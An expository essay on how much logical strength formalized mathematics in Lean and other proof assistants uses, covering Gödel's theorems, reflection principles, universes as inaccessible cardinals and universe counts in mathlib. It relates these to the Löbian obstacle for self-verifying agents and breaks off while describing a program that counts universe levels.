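# How much logical strength formalized mathematics uses, and what that means for self-verifying agents

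## Proof libraries, logical strength and the question of self-trust

A proof assistant is a program that checks every step of mathematical proofs written in a formal language. Mathematicians and computer scientists have used proof assistants to build libraries of many thousands of checked theorems. Every proof in these libraries is explicit down to the axioms, so a program can inspect what a large body of ordinary mathematics assumes. The strength of those assumptions matters to the foundations of mathematics and to the AI safety question of whether an agent that acts only on proofs could ever prove that its successor is safe. A theorem that Kurt Gödel published in 1931 limits what such an agent can prove about any reasoner as strong as itself. How much this limit restricts the agent depends on how much logical strength it needs for its ordinary work.

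### Proof assistants, kernels and libraries

Lean, a proof assistant that dates from 2013, gives a feel for the process. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026), written for general readers, has the infinitude of the primes as its example of a Lean proof. In Lean the theorem can take this form:

```
theorem exists_infinite_primes (n : ℕ) : ∃ p, n ≤ p ∧ Nat.Prime p
```

For every natural number n there is a prime p at least as large as n. The usual proof is Euclid's. Let p be the smallest prime factor of n! + 1. If p were smaller than n, it would divide n!. It would then also divide the difference between n! + 1 and n!, which is 1, but no prime divides 1. A Lean proof must also include a step that most textbooks skip, showing that n! + 1 is not 1 and therefore has a prime factor.

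Authors rarely write the complete formal proof by hand. They give short commands called tactics ("simplify", "argue by induction on n"), which build a proof term, a single expression in Lean's core language. A small separate part of the program, the kernel, then checks that term. According to Lean's reference manual, the kernel does nothing else, so a bug in a tactic cannot let a false theorem through. The proof assistant Rocq, formerly named Coq, also separates tactics from the kernel. Its manual uses the term "de Bruijn criterion", after the Dutch mathematician N. G. de Bruijn, for the idea that the part one has to trust stays small however large the system grows. *What is the kernel?*, by the programmer ammkrn, lists the jobs of Lean's kernel, which include working out an expression's type, deciding whether two expressions are equal by definition, and checking the definitions of new inductive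 types.

A library is a large body of theorems checked in one proof assistant. Lean's library is mathlib, and the Lean community's *Mathlib statistics* lists 220,675 theorems and 107,386 definitions in it, by 588 contributors. Li and colleagues found 8.4 million dependencies among the 308,129 declarations that mathlib held in February 2026, in an analysis that the dashboard *Technical Report* extends. In *Size of lean/mathlib*, Huch (2025) knew of eight proof assistants with more than a million lines of checked material: ACL2, HOL4, Isabelle, Lean, Metamath, Mizar, PVS and Rocq. Some of these systems use much stronger logics than others.

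### What a theory cannot prove about itself

The kernel makes sure that a theorem follows from the axioms. Whether the axioms themselves could lead to a contradiction is a separate matter, and Gödel found a way to state it as a question about whole numbers. Assign a code number to every sentence and every proof of a theory T. Checking a proof is mechanical, so "y is the code of a proof in T of the sentence with code x" becomes a computable relation between two numbers. Then define:

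- Pr_T(x): there is a y such that y codes a proof in T of the sentence with code x.
- Con(T): it is not the case that Pr_T(⌜0 = 1⌝), where ⌜0 = 1⌝ is the code of the sentence "0 = 1".

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem states that if T is consistent, has axioms that a machine can recognize, and contains a modest amount of arithmetic, then T does not prove Con(T). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* outlines the argument. Gödel's first theorem supplies a sentence G that is equivalent, in T, to its own unprovability, and shows that a consistent T does not prove G. One can carry out that reasoning inside T, so T proves "if Con(T) then G". If T also proved Con(T), it would prove G, which the first theorem has just excluded. (An inconsistent theory does prove its own consistency, since it proves everything.)

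A different theory can still prove Con(T). In 1936 Gerhard Gentzen proved ordinary arithmetic consistent using a principle of induction along an infinite ordering that arithmetic cannot prove. We can therefore compare theories by which others they prove consistent. Simpson (2009), in *The Gödel Hierarchy and Reverse Mathematics*, writes T₁ < T₂ when Con(T₁) is a theorem of T₂, and this is what "consistency strength" means. By Gödel's theorem, no consistent theory is below itself in this ordering. Walsh (2021), in *On the Hierarchy of Natural Theories*, uses a slightly looser comparison, in which U is at least as strong as T if Con(U) implies Con(T) over some weak base theory. Theories with quite different axioms can then be equally strong.

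Theories in general do not form a single line under this ordering. Walsh recalls that in some pairs of theories, neither is as strong as the other, and that there are infinite sequences of consistent theories, each weaker than the last. But every known example comes from self-reference and similar tricks. The "natural" theories, which mathematicians arrive at for their own reasons, do line up, though nobody can prove that they must, partly because "natural theory" has no definition. In *Nonlinearity and illfoundedness in the hierarchy of large cardinal consistency strength* (2022), Hamkins doubts that the pattern deserves its reputation and asks why axioms from measure theory and from graph coloring should be comparable at all. Logicians have proved the order of the theories in the table below case by case, so this doubt does not apply to them.

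### The ladder

| Theory | What it allows | A typical theorem |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Primitive recursive arithmetic (PRA) | Functions that a program can compute with loops of preset length; induction only for statements without quantifiers | There are infinitely many primes |
| Peano arithmetic (PA) | Induction for every statement about natural numbers | Ackermann's function, which outgrows every function of PRA, has a value at every input |
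| Second-order arithmetic (Z₂) | Sets of natural numbers, one for each property the language can express | Every Goodstein sequence reaches 0 |
| Higher-order logic (HOL), about bounded Zermelo set theory | Sets of sets of numbers, and so on through any finite number of levels | There are more sets of real numbers than real numbers |
| ZFC, standard set theory | Continuing past all the finite levels | A single set has ℕ, the power set of ℕ, the power set of that, and so on, all as members |
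| ZFC with one inaccessible cardinal | A set so large that the sets inside it satisfy all of ZFC | Con(ZFC) |
| ZFC with two inaccessibles | A second such set, containing the first | Con(ZFC with one inaccessible) |
| ZFC with n + 1 inaccessibles | One more each time | Con(ZFC with n inaccessibles) |

(To form a Goodstein sequence, write a number in base 2, with the exponents in base 2 as well. Change every 2 to a 3 and subtract 1, then change every 3 to a 4 and subtract 1, and go on like this. The numbers usually grow enormously before they come down. PA cannot prove that they always come down.)

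HOL, on the fourth rung, takes some care to place because it is a theory of types, while its neighbors in the upper half of the table are theories of sets. *Weak Systems of Set Theory related to HOL* (Forster, 2023) shows that HOL and a simple typed set theory can each interpret the other. *Embedding Z (or other ZFC fragments) in HOL* (Roux, 2015) puts HOL at exactly the strength of Mac Lane set theory, which is Ernst Zermelo's system except that a property that picks out a subset may not quantify over all sets. Full Zermelo set theory lies between HOL and ZFC in strength. *The Strength of Mac Lane Set Theory* (Mathias) repeats Saunders Mac Lane's view that the restricted system is adequate for much of mathematics.

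In the lower half of the ladder, a theory usually proves the one below it consistent by means of a definition of truth. Working in the stronger theory, one defines what it is for a sentence of the weaker theory to be true, checks that the weaker theory's axioms are true and that its rules preserve truth, and concludes by induction on the length of proofs that all its theorems are true. Since "0 = 1" is not true, the weaker theory does not prove it. The definition requires the extra strength because, as Forster explains, the relation of truth is a set of a higher level than the objects the sentences are about, so the stronger theory must have sets at that level. This is how Z₂ proves PA consistent and how HOL proves Z₂ consistent. HOL also contains a small ladder of its own, in which Forster's typed set theory with k levels has a consistency proof in the same theory with somewhat more levels.

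Higher up the ladder, it is easier to exhibit a model, a structure in which the axioms hold. The ZFC theorem in the table gives one for HOL and for Zermelo's system. For ZFC itself, one needs an inaccessible cardinal, an infinite size beyond any that ZFC proves to exist. McLarty (2010), in *What Does It Take to Prove Fermat's Last Theorem?*, points out that assuming an inaccessible cardinal adds at least one new theorem about whole numbers, Con(ZFC), whereas assuming the continuum hypothesis, for example, adds none. Simpson's version of the ladder continues to measurable and supercompact cardinals.

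Most mathematics seems to need relatively little logical strength. Simpson, following David Hilbert and Paul Bernays, holds that Z₂ proves virtually all the key theorems of analysis, algebra, geometry and combinatorics, with exceptions for very abstract fields such as set-theoretic topology. A surprising amount needs only the lowest level of strength, that of PRA. WKL₀, a subsystem of Z₂ with the same consistency strength as PRA, proves Brouwer's fixed point theorem, the local existence of solutions to ordinary differential equations, and that a continuous function on the interval from 0 to 1 has a maximum. However, these results are about countable or separable objects, which can be encoded as sets of numbers. A library like mathlib tends to state theorems for arbitrary rings or spaces, and Z₂ cannot express them in that generality.

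Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, makes a similar complaint in *Set theory with types* (2025). He calls Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory "much, much too large for any imaginable purpose". He quotes de Bruijn, who thought most mathematicians would be satisfied with ℕ, the functions from ℕ to ℕ, the next level after that, and so on, without the union of the whole series. This corresponds almost exactly to the HOL rung.

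### Reflection principles

Con(T) excludes one disaster, a proof of 0 = 1. It does not guarantee that the theorems of T are true. Take PA and add the axiom "PA is inconsistent". By Gödel's theorem the result is a consistent theory (PA could not refute the new axiom without proving Con(PA)), and yet it has a false theorem. Someone who means to rely on what T proves wants more than consistency, and logicians express the extra assurance with reflection principles. Frittaion (2024), in *Iterating Reflection over Intuitionistic Arithmetic*, gives the two standard ones:

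- Local reflection for T: all sentences of the form Pr_T(⌜φ⌝) → φ, one for each sentence φ. If T proves φ, then φ.
- Uniform reflection for T: all sentences of the form ∀x (Pr_T(⌜φ(ẋ)⌝) → φ(x)), one for each formula φ(x). The dot means that the numeral for x goes into the formula. For every number x, if T proves φ of that number, then φ holds of it.

Either one implies Con(T), as the case where φ is "0 = 1" shows. So T cannot prove every instance of its own reflection principle. Löb's theorem strengthens this by showing that T can prove "if T proves φ, then φ" only when T already proves φ.

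The difference between local and uniform reflection matters for anything that has to rely on T in advance. Suppose one knows that T proves φ(n) for every number n, each case by its own proof. Local reflection gives any single case, but only uniform reflection gives the general statement that φ holds of every number. If φ(x) means "the successor's x-th action is acceptable", the successor's builder wants the general statement.

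The difference between consistency statements and uniform reflection is clearer when each is added repeatedly. One can add Con(T) to T, then add the consistency of the enlarged theory, and continue into the infinite ordinals for as long as a program can describe the stages. Solomon Feferman worked out what such repetition proves when it starts from PA. Frittaion reports that repeated consistency statements and repeated local reflection prove the same theorems, namely those of PA plus every true sentence of the form "all numbers pass this computable test". Repeated uniform reflection proves every true sentence of arithmetic.

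Local reflection gains so little because T, with at most one true sentence of the simple kind added, proves each instance of "if T proves φ, then φ". If T proves φ, the implication follows from φ. If T does not prove φ, the implication follows from the added sentence "no number codes a proof of φ". This argument breaks down for uniform reflection, which covers infinitely many cases in one sentence.

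Repeating consistency statements does not yield new truths without further knowledge. Alan Turing, who had the idea of repeating them, wrote of his own result that "This completeness theorem as usual is of no value". Walsh explains that the trick is to hide the truth one wants to prove in the description of the infinite stage at which one proves it, so one must already know that truth to recognize that the description is a good one.

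One rung of the ladder covers many of these steps. ZFC with one inaccessible proves that ZFC has a model whose natural numbers are the ordinary ones, and hence that everything ZFC proves about arithmetic is true. It therefore proves Con(ZFC), the consistency of ZFC plus Con(ZFC), and so on for a long way. So the number of rungs between two theories is a poor guide to how many steps down one could take from the upper to the lower.

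### Three kinds of strength

People who argue about how strong the mathematics in a proof library is often have different quantities in mind. One is the strength of the foundation, the whole logic that the kernel accepts. Lean's logic has universes, which are types whose members are themselves types, and each extra universe corresponds roughly to an extra inaccessible cardinal, so the foundation is much stronger than ZFC. Another is the strength that a particular proof uses, which may be a small part of what the kernel allows. A third is the strength that the theorem needs, which is the strength of the weakest theory that can prove it, even if nobody has found that proof.

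McLarty distinguishes what a proof uses "in fact" from what it uses "in principle", and the two can differ widely, as they do for Fermat's Last Theorem. McLarty follows the citations in Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof back to work by Alexander Grothendieck and Jean Dieudonné that places small arithmetical objects inside set-theoretic universes, each of which amounts to an inaccessible cardinal. On that reading, the published proof in fact goes beyond ZFC. McLarty thinks the theorem probably needs nothing beyond PA in principle, and Harvey Friedman conjectures that a theory weaker than PRA would do. McLarty writes that routine but destructive rewriting would bring the existing proof down to roughly eighth-order arithmetic, which is weaker than HOL.

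Kevin Buzzard, who is formalizing a modern version of the proof in Lean, rejects the first part. In a discussion that the logician James Hanson started (Hanson (2025), in *Consistency strength bounds from Lean proofs*), Buzzard says that Wiles never used universes. Grothendieck's general treatment of étale cohomology did, but Pierre Deligne had long since redone in ZFC the part that number theorists rely on. Buzzard and McLarty disagree mostly about what it means to "use" an assumption, which a proof on paper leaves open. McLarty counts the assumptions in the published proofs of the theorems cited, while Buzzard counts only those the argument draws on.

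A formal proof leaves less doubt about what it assumes, because every step is explicit, but formalization can add strength that the theorem doesn't need. Buzzard concedes that his Lean proof will use inaccessibles "because of the nature of the software". Lean can list the axioms behind a theorem, but the list doesn't measure the strength used. As Hanson observes, these are axioms in the type theorist's sense, and much of Lean's strength is in its rules. For a constructive proof of Con(PA), the list would be empty, although PA cannot prove Con(PA). Counting the universes in a proof is more informative, but gives only an upper bound on the strength needed.

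Hanson's example is Randall Holmes's proof that the set theory New Foundations is consistent, which Sky Wilshaw formalized in Lean. Holmes believes it works in a theory weaker than ZFC. However, counting universes could hardly lower the upper bound on the strength the proof needs below about one inaccessible cardinal.

Needed strength is the hardest to determine, because it is a claim about all possible proofs. Reverse mathematics gives exact answers for some theorems. Logicians prove a theorem from an axiom, then prove the axiom from the theorem, both over a weak base theory. If both proofs succeed, no weaker axiom is enough. For example, the Bolzano–Weierstrass theorem (every bounded sequence of real numbers has a convergent subsequence) is equivalent to an axiom that gives a set for each property definable by quantifying only over natural numbers. Simpson counts several hundred theorems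 with such equivalences, and they fall into five classes, all inside Z₂. Nobody has done this work for a typical mathlib theorem, and an upper bound is the best one can expect.

### The self-verifying agent

A self-verifying agent builds a successor only after proving that the successor's actions will be acceptable. The successor may then build its own successor, and so on. LessWrong's entry on the subject calls this "tiling", and takes trust to mean a formal proof that whatever later agents conclude will be true. Such a proof requires a reflection principle for the successor's theory, so an agent that reasons in a theory T cannot, in general, approve a successor that also reasons in T. This is called the Löbian obstacle. The agent can approve a successor that reasons in a weaker theory that T proves sound, but logical strength then falls with each approval. *Understanding Trust* (Demski,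 Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) drops the requirement of proof and studies agents that maximize expected utility instead.

How much logical strength an agent can give up depends on the theory it starts from and the weakest theory it can still work in. If it starts from a foundation like Lean's and its work needs only PA, or even HOL, it can give up a lot. But the weakest theory that proves the theorems it needs may be too weak to work in. McLarty expects that any proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in a weak theory will be longer than the known one, and that people will find and understand it only by way of a proof in a stronger theory. An agent confined to the weak theory might therefore never find a proof, even if one exists. It may need to keep something closer to the strength that working proofs use, which one can try to measure in the libraries. If that strength also turns out to be low, is there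 enough room above it for an agent to vouch for its successors, and for them to vouch for theirs?

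## How a universe in Lean or Rocq becomes an inaccessible cardinal

The stronger an agent's foundation, the more logical strength it has beyond what its working mathematics needs. In Lean and Rocq, most of the foundation's strength comes from universes. A universe lets one write "let A be any type" inside the formal language, which mathematicians need to define groups or spaces in general. Although universes don't look like large cardinals, a few rules about them, combined with the axiom of choice, are enough to build models of ZFC, and then of ZFC with inaccessible cardinals.

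### Why types come in levels

In type theory every expression has a type. The number 3 has type ℕ, and ℕ is an expression too, so it also needs a type. Jean-Yves Girard found that the simplest choice, a single type U that contains every type including itself, leads to a paradox. Carneiro's lecture slides on Lean's logic, *Lean4Lean* (2024), state that if U is a member of U, then every type has a member. Propositions are types in Lean, and their members are their proofs, so every proposition would have a proof.

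The remedy is an infinite hierarchy of universes, in which ℕ belongs to Type 0, Type 0 belongs to Type 1, and so on. If A is in Type m and B is in Type n, the type of functions from A to B is in Type max(m, n). An inductive type is defined by listing the ways to construct its members, called constructors. If a constructor takes an argument whose type is in Type n, the inductive type must be in Type n or higher.

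Prop, the universe of propositions, is exempt from the ordinary rule. A proof of "every natural number is even or odd" is a function that takes each number to a proof, so the ordinary rule would put this statement in Type 0 along with ℕ. Lean instead puts "for all x in A, P(x)" in Prop whenever each P(x) is in Prop, however high A's universe is, so a proposition can quantify over all of Type 5. This makes Prop impredicative. To prevent the exemption from causing an inconsistency, Lean lets one use a proof that some x has a property to derive further propositions, but not, in general, to extract x and build a function or a set from it.

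### Sets as trees

In 1978 Peter Aczel published a way to build sets inside a type theory. A set is determined by its elements, which are sets themselves, so one can picture it as a tree with a branch for each element. In Lean the definition takes two lines:

```
inductive V : Type 1
  | sup (A : Type 0) (f : A → V) : V
```

A set consists of a type A in Type 0, whose elements label the branches, and a function f that gives the tree at the end of each branch. Because the constructor takes any type in Type 0 as an argument, V itself must be in Type 1.

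Different trees can represent the same set. For example, a tree with two branches that both end in the empty set represents {∅, ∅}, which is the same set as {∅}. Equality of trees, written x ≈ y, is therefore defined by recursion. It holds when every branch of x ends in a tree equal to the one at the end of some branch of y, and vice versa. Logicians call this relation bisimulation. Membership, x ∈ y, holds when x ≈ z for some tree z at the end of a branch of y. The axiom of Extensionality, that sets with the same elements are equal, follows from the definition of ≈. The axiom of Foundation, which excludes infinite descent through membership, follows by induction on trees.

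Most of the remaining axioms say that some set exists, so each requires a type of branch labels in Type 0.

| Axiom | Labels for the new tree | What makes this possible |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Empty set | None | A type with no members |
| Pairing, {x, y} | true and false | The Booleans |
| Union of x | Pairs: a branch of x, then a branch of the tree at its end | Types of pairs |
| Infinity | The natural numbers | ℕ |
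| Separation, {z ∈ x : P(z)} | The labels of x whose trees satisfy P | Impredicative Prop |
| Power set of x | The functions from the labels of x to Prop | Impredicative Prop |
| Replacement | The labels of the original set | A choice or description axiom |

Separation needs impredicativity because P may quantify over all sets, that is, over V, which is in Type 1. Impredicativity keeps P(z) in Prop, so the labels that satisfy it form a type in Type 0. The power set also relies on impredicativity. Prop is a member of Type 0, so the functions from a type A in Type 0 to Prop form another type in Type 0. These functions include every property of the labels, even those defined by quantifying over larger types.

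Replacement is harder to prove. Under this axiom, if a relation pairs each element of a set with exactly one set, then those paired sets also form a set. *Large Model Constructions for Second-Order ZF in Dependent Type Theory* (Kirst and Smolka, 2018) shows that this is easy for a function F from V to V, since one can keep the labels and apply F to the tree at the end of each branch. But set theory supplies only a relation and a proof that exactly one suitable set exists for each element, and without the axiom of choice, Lean's rules do not let one extract that set from the proof. Lean's axiom of choice makes this possible by returning a member of any type proved to have one. Kirst and Smolka use a weaker assumption, an operator that returns a tree when given a property that fits exactly one set. They point out that Replacement in turn yields such an operator, so no weaker assumption would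 suffice.

In *Sets in Types, Types in Sets* (1997), Werner adapted Aczel's construction to Coq's logic and checked the basic encoding in Coq. Aczel's type theory had no impredicative Prop, and Werner's main change was to translate the statements of set theory into Prop. To obtain set theory's own axiom of choice, Werner assumed a second choice axiom that returns equal values for equivalent arguments. Without it, one might choose different elements from two branches that end in equal sets.

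ZFC also uses excluded middle, the principle that every proposition is true or false. Lean's core library derives it from choice and propositional extensionality, the axiom that equivalent propositions are equal. Choice alone would not be enough. *Global Choice without Excluded Middle in Dependent Type Theory* (Park, 2026) constructs a model of a type theory close to Lean's in which there is a choice operator but excluded middle is false.

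### Counting universes against cardinals

From here on, "k universes" means Type 0 up to Type (k − 1), not counting Prop. The trees above use two universes, one for the labels and one for the trees, and give a model of ZFC without any inaccessible cardinals.

With a third universe, we can repeat the construction a level higher, labeling branches with types from Type 1. The old type V is in Type 1, so after copying every old tree into the new type, we can form a tree with one branch for each old tree. This tree is the set of all small sets, which Werner calls "Big".

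The size of this set is an inaccessible cardinal. An uncountable cardinal κ is inaccessible if it meets two conditions:

- If a set has fewer than κ elements, so does its power set.
- If one takes fewer than κ cardinals, all below κ, their supremum is also below κ.

The first condition holds for the small sets because the functions from a type in Type 0 to Prop form a type in Type 0. The second holds because one can join a family of types from Type 0, indexed by another type from Type 0, without leaving Type 0. Werner proved in Coq that Big is closed under power sets but had not finished the theory of ordinals needed for the rest. Kirst and Smolka later built models in Coq with exactly n Grothendieck universes, sets closed under all the operations of set theory, for any chosen n. (Their n runs one ahead of the number of inaccessibles, because the smallest such universe consists of the sets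 that are finite all the way down.)

Each further universe adds one more inaccessible, so n + 2 universes give a model of ZFC with n inaccessibles. Werner states this as his final theorem, though he writes n + 1 in the introduction to the same paper. In a discussion that Lau (2025) began, Carneiro explains the offset by saying that Lean's universes are themselves inaccessible but need not contain an inaccessible.

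For the converse one starts in set theory and builds a model of the type theory. Werner did this for Coq's logic in the same paper, and Carneiro did it for Lean's in 2019. The model takes types literally as sets:

- Prop is the set {∅, {•}}. A false proposition is the empty set, and a true one has a single member, •, which stands for all of its proofs.
- The type of functions from A to B is the set of all functions from A to B.
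- Type 0, Type 1 and so on are the sets V_κ for an increasing series of inaccessibles κ, where V_κ contains everything one can reach from the empty set in fewer than κ rounds of taking power sets.

The cardinals have to be inaccessible so that each universe is closed under function types and inductive types. A proof of a contradiction in Lean would correspond to a member of the empty set, so Lean is consistent if the cardinals exist. In the online discussion *Set theory* (Paz, 2024), Carneiro notes that building the tree type V inside this model of Lean gives back the sets in V_κ, where κ is the first cardinal in the series.

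Werner's two theorems together put the theories in an alternating order. Here "≤" means that if the theory on the right is consistent, so is the one on the left, and the type theories include choice and excluded middle:

```
ZFC  ≤  2 universes  ≤  ZFC + 1 inaccessible  ≤  3 universes  ≤  ZFC + 2 inaccessibles  ≤  ...
```

A single Lean proof is finite, so it can use only finitely many universes. Carneiro's soundness theorem therefore assigns each derivation a number k such that k inaccessibles are enough to interpret it correctly. One can use strong limit cardinals for the universes above that level, since they satisfy the first of the two conditions above and ZFC proves that they exist. These upper universes lack some closure properties, but this does not affect a proof that does not use those properties.

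In *Theory of Lean with n universes* (Rute, 2024), another online discussion, Carneiro sums up the result by saying that a theorem whose proof uses n universes holds in ZFC with n inaccessibles, "up to a bit of fencepost error". To make "uses" precise, he imagines a kernel that gives an error on any universe above Sort 18, which is Type 17. Any theorem that still passes uses 18 universes and holds in ZFC with 18 inaccessibles. Werner needs one fewer inaccessible for consistency, but assuming n inaccessibles for n universes is safer when transferring actual theorems.

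The logician François Dorais objected that the kernel might pass through high universes without this being visible. For example, Con(ZFC) is a statement about numbers and needs nothing above Type 0, but Lean's proof of it uses Type 1. Carneiro replied that the count has to cover the whole derivation that the kernel checks, including the steps where it treats two types as equal. Under that definition, the use of Type 1 counts. Counting universes this way for a real library is harder than defining the count.

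The 2019 proof's definition of a type's level relies on the theorem that an expression has only one type up to definitional equality. Carneiro later found a gap in the proof of that theorem while formalizing it. The slides call the theorem a conjecture that Carneiro still believes, and mention another way to prove soundness without it. *Lean4Lean* (2024), which reports the formalization, adds that the 2019 proof does not directly cover some newer features of Lean 4, such as nested inductive types.

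### The same theorems about numbers

Consistency results alone don't show whether Lean and set theory prove the same theorems. For example, adding the false axiom "PA is inconsistent" to PA gives a theory with the same consistency strength but different theorems. In *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, Bresolin and Mamino (2026) ask what a mathematician who believes in set theory should make of a Lean proof of the twin prime conjecture. Knowing that Lean is consistent would not be enough to accept the conjecture.

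A sentence of second-order arithmetic, which may quantify over natural numbers and sets of natural numbers, has a proof in Lean exactly when it has a proof in ZFC plus, for each natural number n, an axiom that at least n inaccessible cardinals exist. A mathematician who accepts that set theory should therefore accept any such sentence proved in Lean. The result depends on translating the sentence in the usual way, using Lean's ℕ on one side and set theory's finite ordinals on the other. The translation matters because Lean can also build nonstandard models of ZFC whose "natural numbers" include a code for a proof of a contradiction in ZFC.

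Suppose first that set theory proves the sentence. The proof uses finitely many axioms, so it needs only n inaccessibles for some finite n, and the sentence holds in Werner's trees for that n. Bresolin and Mamino then match each Lean number with a tree for the corresponding finite ordinal, match sets of numbers in the same way, and show by induction on formulas that a sentence holds in the trees exactly when it holds in ℕ. They have formalized this step in Lean.

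If instead Lean proves the sentence, then the sentence holds in Carneiro's set-theoretic model, given enough inaccessibles. The model's ℕ is a copy of the ordinary natural numbers, with all of their subsets, so the sentence is true in set theory too. *Do Lean and Set theory prove the same arithmetic facts?* (Rute, 2025) contains the same argument in informal form, and Hanson suggests there that the argument extends beyond arithmetic to any structure that both systems define uniquely up to a unique isomorphism.

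Arithmetic matters most for a self-verifying agent. "This program never takes an unacceptable action" is a sentence about numbers once programs and actions are coded as numbers, provided acceptability is definable in arithmetic. For such sentences, Lean and the matching set theory differ only in convenience.

### Universes that stay weak

Universes alone do not give this strength. Per Martin-Löf's type theory has a hierarchy of universes and well-founded trees, but it is weaker than second-order arithmetic and much weaker than ZFC. It has no impredicative Prop, so a proposition belongs at the level of whatever it quantifies over. A property that quantifies over all sets is therefore at the level of V, which is too high for it to help label branches, and the constructions for Power set and for Separation in general both fail. Replacement still holds. In this theory a proof that every x has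 some y contains a function that gives a y for each x, so Aczel could verify Replacement without assuming choice.

Constructive logic also partly explains the weakness. Dorais's *On the structure of universes in HoTT* adds the axiom of choice to homotopy type theory, a descendant of Martin-Löf's system. Excluded middle follows, and each universe then contains a model of ZFC. Once every proposition is either true or false, a type with two members can serve as Prop.

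Logicians had expected Lean's logic to lose much of its strength without choice, since choice supplies Replacement. A related system gave this expectation some support. Martin-Löf's type theory with one universe, Aczel's trees and an impredicative type of propositions is as strong as Zermelo set theory with some further levels of sets, which is well short of ZF. But that system lacks excluded middle and any passage from propositions to types.

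*CIC + EM + Con(ZF)* (Carneiro, September 2026) showed that excluded middle is enough to keep the strength. Two of Lean's universes and excluded middle, with no form of choice, prove the consistency of ZF. The proof uses an exception to the rule against extracting objects from proofs. An element x is accessible under a relation R if everything R-below x is accessible, which roughly means that one cannot descend from x forever. Accessibility is a proposition, but Lean lets users define a function into any type by recursion on a proof of accessibility, because programs that recurse along a well-founded order need this.

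Carneiro uses the recursion to turn a description of a set into the set. The key case is an ordinal, which the recursion recovers as the union of the successors of enough smaller ordinals. It works down a tree, calling itself on the children of each node and collecting the values. Which children exist depends on propositions that no program could decide, but the recursion doesn't need to decide them. For any proposition P and set t, it can take the union of copies of t, one for each proof of P. This union is t if P is true and the empty set if P is false.

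At a limit ordinal, one needs a family of smaller ordinals that is unbounded below it, and without choice there is no evident way to select one. Carneiro uses every family that a formula can define at once. If this reaches every ordinal, the tree type V satisfies Replacement and is a model of ZF. If it misses some ordinal ρ, then no function definable over V_ρ maps a set in V_ρ to an unbounded set of ordinals below ρ, so V_ρ satisfies Replacement and is a model of ZF.

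The formal proof takes about 2,000 lines of Lean. Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of the code and proposed both the recursion and the rule for limit ordinals. The theorem takes excluded middle as a hypothesis, and Lean's list of axioms used is empty. Hanson's warning that this list does not measure logical strength therefore applies to theories far stronger than arithmetic. Carneiro expects n + 2 universes without choice to give ZF with n inaccessible cardinals but has not checked this.

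The theory's strength is also unknown when recursion on accessibility is allowed only for types in Type 0. According to Carneiro, most well-founded recursion in ordinary mathematics and programming is of this kind, so much everyday work might fit in a weaker logic.

### Every finite part, but not the whole

The matching set theory has a separate axiom "there are at least n inaccessibles" for each natural number n. Replacing these with the single axiom "there are infinitely many inaccessibles" gives a stronger theory. In *Singular homology and universes* (Gouëzel, 2025), Hanson corrects Buzzard on this point, and Carneiro explains the difference. The separate axioms provide any finite number of inaccessibles, with proofs that get longer as the number grows, but unlike the single axiom, they do not provide a set that contains infinitely many of them.

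The single axiom and the series of separate axioms differ in which arithmetic statements they prove. Under the single axiom, the sets below the (n + 1)th inaccessible form a model of ZFC with n inaccessibles. This argument works for all n at once, so the single axiom proves that "for every n, ZFC with n inaccessibles is consistent." Hanson points out that this statement is equivalent to the consistency of Lean. The single axiom therefore proves Con(Lean), which Lean cannot prove if it is consistent. Bresolin and Mamino describe their set theory as ZFC with "infinitely many" inaccessibles. Their theorem would be false if this meant the single axiom, but their proof uses ZFC with n inaccessibles for one n at a time, and is correct for the separate axioms.

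Lean can nevertheless prove that its fragment with k universes is consistent, for each fixed k ≥ 1. ZFC with k inaccessibles proves this fragment consistent by constructing Carneiro's model. Lean with k + 2 universes contains a model of that set theory, built from trees. The natural numbers in the tree model match Lean's own, so the consistency result carries over to Lean.

The argument also gives the stronger assurance that a self-verifying agent needs, which is uniform reflection for the arithmetical theorems of each fragment. Anything a fragment proves about numbers is true in Carneiro's model, so it is true of the trees' natural numbers and therefore of ℕ. Lean can carry out this proof using at most two further universes.

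Lean cannot prove the single statement that all of its fragments are consistent. This statement is equivalent to Con(Lean), because a proof of a contradiction in Lean would be finite and so would lie in some fragment. Kirst and Smolka show where a proof by induction fails. Their induction step turns a model with n Grothendieck universes into one with n + 1, but the new model is one type universe higher. A formal statement about every n needs one type universe for all the models, and no fixed universe is high enough.

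Dorais considers adding the missing family of universes indexed by the natural numbers. The induction then succeeds, but the family must belong to a further universe, whose sets include infinitely many inaccessibles. The enlarged theory proves the old one consistent but, like the old one, cannot prove its own consistency.

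## Counting the universe levels that Lean's mathlib uses

An agent that did all its mathematics in a fragment of Lean with a fixed number of universes could justify its conclusions about numbers by using slightly more universes in Lean. How useful this is depends on how many universes working mathematics needs, and a count for mathlib has been available since December 2021.

Buzzard (2018) had raised the question earlier, in *How many universes did I use?* He had just finished a Lean proof from algebraic geometry and wanted to check that it stayed inside Type 0, as the usual proof in ZFC seemed to. Carneiro replied that it is "rather delicate" to say which parts of Lean's type theory make sense in ZFC. Even the definition of a ring goes beyond Type 0. In Lean, "ring" is a function that takes any type in Type 0 and returns the type of ring structures on it, and a function defined on all of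 Type 0 belongs to Type 1.

Most guesses were low. Bars (2021) started a discussion in March, *Highest universe level encountered in practice*, where Carneiro said he had never seen anything above Type 1 "for non-artificial things". His examples from Type 1 were ordinals, cardinals and the tree model of set theory. Dillies (2021) asked the question again in December, in *Highest universe in mathlib*. Buzzard expected Type 1 to be enough, and the mathematician Johan Commelin was certain that Type 2 would be. Carneiro then wrote a program to find out.

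### Carneiro's program

The Lean Language Reference's *Universes* chapter defines Sort 0 as Prop and Type n as Sort (n + 1), so Type 0 is Sort 1 and Type 3 is Sort 4. Most of mathlib does not name particular universes, however. Its declarations (definitions, theorems and axioms) have universe parameters, which the user of the declaration can set to any level. The identity function, for example, has this signature:

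```
id.{u} {α : Sort u} (x : α) : α
```

One cannot read a level off this line, because u could be anything. Carneiro's program therefore computes a formula for each declaration and puts in numbers only at the end:

1. Go through every part of the declaration's type and of its value. For a theorem, the type is the statement and the value is the proof.
2. Wherever a universe Sort l appears, record l, which may be a formula such as u + 1.
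3. Wherever another declaration appears, find its formula by the same procedure, and substitute the levels at which this declaration uses it.
4. Take the maximum of everything recorded. This is the declaration's own formula, and the program stores it so that it analyzes each declaration only once.
5. After doing this for the whole library, set all remaining parameters to 0 and report the largest result.

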